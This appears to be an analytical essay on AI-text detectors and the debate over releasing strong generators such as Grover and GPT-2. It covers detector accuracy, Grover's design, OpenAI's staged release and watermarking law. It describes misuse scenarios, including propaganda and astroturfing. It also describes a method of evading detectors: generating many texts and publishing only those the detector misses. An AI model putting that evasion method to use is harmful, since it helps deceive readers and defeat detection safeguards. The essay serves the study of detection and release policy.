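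The decline is uneven, however. Song and colleagues found that the smaller RoBERTa detector averaged an AUC of 0.82 on four earlier collections, close to Binoculars at 0.86. The RoBERTa detector reached 0.98 on HC3, a 2023 set of answers by ChatGPT and by people. Performance evidently depends on the kind of text and the choice of human examples as well as on the age of the generator.

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared the smaller RoBERTa detector with three commercial ones. They used 1,992 human passages written before 2020, including news, reviews, résumés and novels, and matching passages generated by GPT-4.1, two Claude 4 models and Gemini 2.0 Flash. RoBERTa's AUC ranged from 0.40 to 0.78 depending on the genre and generating model, while none of the commercial detectors fell below 0.96.

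In both studies, the old detector separated recent machine text from human text poorly, but it failed in different ways. In Song and colleagues' test, it wrongly flagged 17% of human texts. Jabarian and Imas report false-positive rates of 31% to 78% even with thresholds tuned to each genre, and about 90% or more at fixed thresholds. Differences in genre or in how the teams prepared the texts might explain some of the gap. Jabarian and Imas's figures would also look like this if their labels were swapped and the detector had in fact passed nearly everything as human, which would be closer to Song and colleagues' result. The published figures don't show which explanation is right, so neither study's false-positive rates reliably predict how the detector would perform elsewhere.

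Either rate would be far too high to justify accusing anyone. Hugging Face, which hosts the OpenAI detector, strongly advises against using it to accuse students of submitting text generated by ChatGPT.

Current commercial classifiers are far more accurate. Epoch AI, a research group, tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on human writing, AI text from short prompts, and AI text imitating a particular author. According to the technology news site The Decoder, each classifier missed at most 0.7% of the AI text from short prompts. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages as AI, while Originality.ai flagged 19, or 3.8%. Detection rates fell when the AI text imitated an author's style.

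Even with these results, the base-rate problem remains. A detector that raised no false alarms in 495 passages could still have a false-alarm rate of about 0.6%. At that rate, if 1% of posts were machine-written and the detector caught nearly all of them, people would have written more than a third of the posts it flagged.

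## The argument that releasing strong generators helps defenders

"Defending Against Neural Fake News", the paper that introduced Grover, argues that researchers should release strong generators because defenders need them. It bases this argument on Grover's success at detecting its own articles. At the time, OpenAI was withholding the larger GPT-2 models for fear that attackers would use them. Both sides accepted that releasing a model's weights can help attackers as well as defenders, but they disagreed about who would gain more.

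### How Grover writes an article

GPT-2 continues whatever opening it receives, which gives a propagandist little control. Zellers and colleagues wanted to study an adversary who needs a complete article on a chosen subject, in the style of a chosen outlet. Grover therefore treats an article as five fields and learns their joint probability:

p(domain, date, authors, headline, body)

The domain is the outlet's web address, which indirectly sets the style. To generate a field, Grover is given any other fields the user has supplied, followed by a token that marks the start of the missing field. It then samples one token at a time until it produces the one that marks the field's end.

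During training, the team split each article's fields, such as its headline and body, at random into two groups, and Grover learned to predict one group followed by the other. If it had always read the fields in the same order, it could have written a body from a headline but not the reverse. The team also left out some fields at random so that Grover could work from incomplete information. A user can supply an outlet, a date and a headline linking vaccines to autism, and Grover will write the body. It can then generate an author's name and replace the headline with one that suits the new article better.

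### The case for release

Zellers and colleagues began by showing that the threat was real. They gave the 1.5B Grover the outlet, date, authors and headline of articles from known propaganda sites and had it write new versions. Mechanical Turk workers then rated 100 articles of each kind, three to an article. On a three-point scale, trustworthiness averaged 2.42 for Grover's versions and 2.19 for the human originals. The workers judged whether an article seemed to come from a trustworthy source, which is largely a matter of style. Grover could evidently make crude propaganda look more professional, but the test did not measure whether readers believed it.

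Rebuilding Grover would also be cheap. Training the largest version took two weeks on 256 cores of Google's TPU chips and cost about $25,000, and collecting the news articles cost another $10,000. Zellers and colleagues concluded that real adversaries could already afford this, so secrecy would not stop them. Grover was also the best detector in their tests, so keeping such generators private would leave defenders with "little recourse".

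Rowan Zellers, the paper's lead author, gave more reasons for the release in *Why We Released Grover* (2019), an essay in the online magazine The Gradient. He argued that current generators could do only limited harm, because long generated articles are relatively easy to detect and a person still has to direct the writing. He also argued that a serious adversary would train a larger model rather than use Grover's weights, but researchers needed the weights to study new sampling methods and subjects. Zellers considered letting researchers query a model without seeing its weights, but expected that this would either fail to prevent misuse or hamper research. The way OpenAI handled access to GPT-2 had already caused some resentment. OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full model before the February announcement, as the digital rights group EFF noted, while most researchers had only the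 smallest version.

These grounds are partly in tension. If serious adversaries train larger models, defenders who rely on Grover will face generators bigger than their detector. Zellers and colleagues describe Grover as effective even then, but the 124M version was right only 71.3% of the time on text from the 1.5B version. The claim of limited harm also applies only to weak generators, so it does not justify releasing a model that writes well enough to do serious damage, which is the kind defenders would most need to study.

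### Do defenders need the weights?

Even if a generator makes the best detector, its developer need not release the generator. Detectors learn from a generator's outputs, which the developer can publish without the weights. OpenAI did this in May 2019, and later trained RoBERTa, an unrelated public model, to recognise GPT-2's text from enough examples. Zellers and colleagues report that Grover, trained as a detector only on its own articles and real ones, was 96% accurate on news written by the 1.5B GPT-2. That result supports releasing at least one strong generator, but it also shows that defenders can have some defence against a model whose weights stay private.

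However, a fixed set of outputs covers only the settings its publisher chose. OpenAI's dataset had no nucleus samples, and detectors trained on either kind of text it did contain were much less accurate on nucleus text.

OpenAI could also have published nucleus samples, but it could not have published samples for every subject and every fine-tuned version that an adversary might create. The Middlebury study suggests that fine-tuning can badly weaken detection, and researchers need the model's weights to study this.

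Defenders can be given strong generators without releasing them to everyone. The Middlebury centre was one of four partners to which OpenAI gave access to its larger models. Another, the University of Texas at Austin, was studying how detectable GPT-2's text remained after fine-tuning. The main drawback of these partnerships was their small scale. The Grover team had given its largest model to more than 30 research teams by the time of Zellers's essay, whereas Solaiman and colleagues describe extensive negotiations over each of OpenAI's agreements. They suggested vetting researchers once for access to several models, but noted that more partners would raise the risk of leaks.

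The detection results therefore support, at most, the conclusion that qualified researchers should have access to weights. Zellers and colleagues stressed the importance of "public release" in their abstract, but at the end of the paper they described releasing their models to researchers.

### OpenAI's reply and the public dispute

Solaiman and colleagues agreed that releasing generators has benefits, but replied that it also enables misuse and that defences "are not impenetrable". They noted that detection studies often assumed an adversary with limited options, while a real one could change the sampling method or fine-tune the model.

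Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, written the day after the announcement, described academic language researchers' reaction to OpenAI's caution as largely negative. One critic, Hugh Zhang, wrote in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) that the best defence was public awareness. In his account, Stalin's doctored photographs worked because people did not know that photographs could be faked, whereas Photoshop has done little damage because everyone knows about it. Zhang argued that secrecy suits destructive weapons but that deceptive technologies lose most of their power once people understand them. He accepted that a short delay might be sensible if OpenAI committed to a release date.

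Eric Zelikman defended OpenAI in *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). Zelikman worried most about astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support. Fake comments on net neutrality sent to the US communications regulator had been easy to recognise because they were nearly identical, but GPT-2 could vary the wording at almost no cost. Zelikman argued that knowing about such fakes would not be enough, because people who could not tell them from real comments might have to give up anonymity or talk only to those they already trusted. Zelikman favoured sharing the model under contract with selected non-profit institutions and thought that withholding it from the public would give lawmakers some time, but conceded that governments and large companies could build their own.

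Astroturfing is a difficult case for the Grover argument. Zellers relied on the length of news articles to make detection easier, but comments are short, and even OpenAI's best detector was less accurate on short texts. Releasing a generator could therefore help attackers write fake comments well before it helped defenders detect them reliably.

### Does publication favour attackers?

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, traced much of the case for release to computer security, where researchers routinely publish software flaws after giving the manufacturer time to respond. This often helps defenders, because a programmer can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Text generators exploit people's habit of assuming that fluent writing comes from a person, which is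 much harder to fix than a software flaw.

A detector is the closest equivalent to a software patch, but attackers can use it too. If it catches 92 of every 100 generated articles, an attacker with a copy can generate 100, discard the 92 it flags and publish the other eight. This takes some extra computing. Shevlane and Dafoe cite a test in which the Grover team filtered articles this way. The remaining articles were harder to detect until the detector had trained on many of them. But Zellers and colleagues found that a similar method worked poorly on very long texts, so the danger may be greater for short ones.

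In Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, how much publication helps attackers or defenders depends on what they could have done without it. Attackers benefit most if they are skilled enough to use a model but not to create one. Defenders benefit less if they would have made the discovery themselves, as large platforms such as Facebook may, since they employ many AI researchers. Defenders also need an effective solution that they can afford to deploy. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They leave aside the other benefits of open science, which might still justify publication.

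Their framework identifies what to measure but provides no measurements, so it cannot settle the question for Grover or GPT-2. It may also understate how much release helps defenders, because it focuses on large platforms. Released weights matter most to defenders such as university researchers and small websites, because they could not easily have trained a 1.5B-parameter model themselves.

### Grover's release and the copies of GPT-2

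The Grover team released its models in stages. In June 2019 it published the code and the weights of the smaller models, and gave the largest model only to researchers who applied. Zellers called this vetting "far from ideal" because it took time and the team had made up its own rules. On 17 September 2019, the team let anyone download the largest model. It saw little harm in this because several months had passed and other groups had released large models. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 that November.

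Meanwhile, others were trying to rebuild GPT-2. In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he had trained a model of the same size. He planned to publish it on 1 July unless someone convinced him not to. Google provided the computing power for free, and Leahy spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money. After discussions with OpenAI and others, he decided to keep the model private.

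Leahy's model was much weaker than the original. In an *Addendum*, he reported a perplexity of 109 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting words in long passages, where OpenAI's model scored 8.6. He doubted that his model wrote as well as even the smallest GPT-2, though he thought it might give someone else a head start. He described his decision as mostly symbolic, a sign of willingness to cooperate.

In August, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University had more success. *OpenGPT-2* reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most datasets, and the team published its weights. Two master's students with no previous experience of language modelling did the replication, using about $50,000 worth of computing. They started from Grover's published code, changed it to match GPT-2's training objective and kept most of Grover's settings. They also cited the Grover paper's argument that large language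 models are needed to counter machine-written text.

The Brown replication supports the claim that determined outsiders could rebuild GPT-2, but the students had help from an earlier release, which gave them working code for a model of the same design and size. Leahy, by contrast, had at least as much hardware as OpenAI and still produced a weak model. If each release makes the next replication easier, the argument that secrecy is futile becomes partly self-fulfilling. To avoid this problem, Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, and not discount the risk because someone else will soon publish.

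Withholding a generator could only delay access to comparable models. By 2024, training a GPT-2-class model from scratch cost around $20, according to Willison's *GPT-2 five years later* (2024).

### Detection in OpenAI's November decision

OpenAI said it published the 1.5B weights in November 2019 "to facilitate detection of outputs of GPT-2 models". In the same announcement, it called detection a long-term challenge and said its own detector was not accurate enough to use alone. These statements are consistent, since researchers can study a model to improve an unreliable detection method, but they show that OpenAI released GPT-2 without a dependable defence.

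Its other grounds had little to do with detection. Kreps and McCain, at Cornell University, had asked people to rate GPT-2's news stories and combined their judgements of clarity, accuracy and believability into a credibility score out of 10:

| GPT-2 version | Credibility score |
|---|---|
| 355M | 6.07 |
| 774M | 6.72 |
| 1.5B | 6.91 |

The 774M model was already public, so OpenAI reasoned that releasing the largest model, with 1.5B parameters, would add little risk. That comparison is reasonable for a single decision but weaker as a general rule, because small increases in risk can add up to a large one without any single release looking dangerous. Comparing the models' average outputs may also understate what a propagandist would gain. Solaiman and colleagues note that the 1.5B model's advantage lay mainly in its best outputs, and a propagandist can choose those.

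OpenAI also reported no strong evidence of misuse. It had monitored public forums and seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but found no code or actual cases. This was some evidence about amateurs but little about governments or sophisticated criminals, whose work OpenAI acknowledged it could not easily observe. Finally, OpenAI wanted to complete its staged release so that developers of later models would have a full example to learn from, even though others had published larger models since August.

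Solaiman and colleagues say that research on detection helped give them confidence to publish, along with beneficial uses, the limited evidence of planned misuse and cooperation with other researchers. OpenAI also released its detector, though it admitted that this would help adversaries evade it. Publishing the weights let researchers test the full model under any sampling setting, but it also let anyone fine-tune the model to produce text that existing detectors might miss.

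### Pairing generators with detectors

In July, Zellers proposed that researchers should be able to reproduce each other's work in full, but should avoid releasing attacks without accompanying defences. Under one possible scheme, the community would first study the code of a smaller model, and reviewers would then vote on whether to release the full weights. Zellers presented this as a sketch and wanted the people affected to help set the rules.

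Supplying a useful detector became harder as generators improved. In January 2023, two months after launching ChatGPT, OpenAI released a free classifier for detecting text from a range of AI systems. OpenAI reported that, on a deliberately difficult set of English texts, the classifier identified 26% of the AI-written ones and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written ones. OpenAI withdrew it in July 2023 because of its low accuracy. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) states that both people and detection models find generated output harder to recognise as its quality rises.

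Some researchers wanted to make detection the developer's responsibility. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2023 paper by Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues titled *Generative AI Models Should Include Detection Mechanisms as a Condition for Public Release*. A developer could meet such a condition by watermarking, which builds a hidden statistical pattern into the generated text. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023) notes that a company offering a chatbot could also offer a detection service, but that people might not trust the company to judge its own output.

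*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) took a milder approach, scoring AI developers on what they disclosed. A developer earned a point for disclosing any detection mechanism, such as a watermark, a trained detector or a stored copy of all outputs to compare against. A developer that reported having no such mechanism also earned the point.

Legislators have concentrated on labelling. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) explains that the EU's AI Act requires providers to put machine-readable marks in AI-generated output. The Act also requires disclosure of AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. Marking is difficult to enforce once a developer has released a model's weights, because someone running the model privately can change the sampling rule and remove any watermark that depends on it. California's AI Transparency Act, as passed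 in 2024, comes closer to the condition in Knott and colleagues' title by requiring large providers to offer a free detection tool, but only for images, video and audio, not text.
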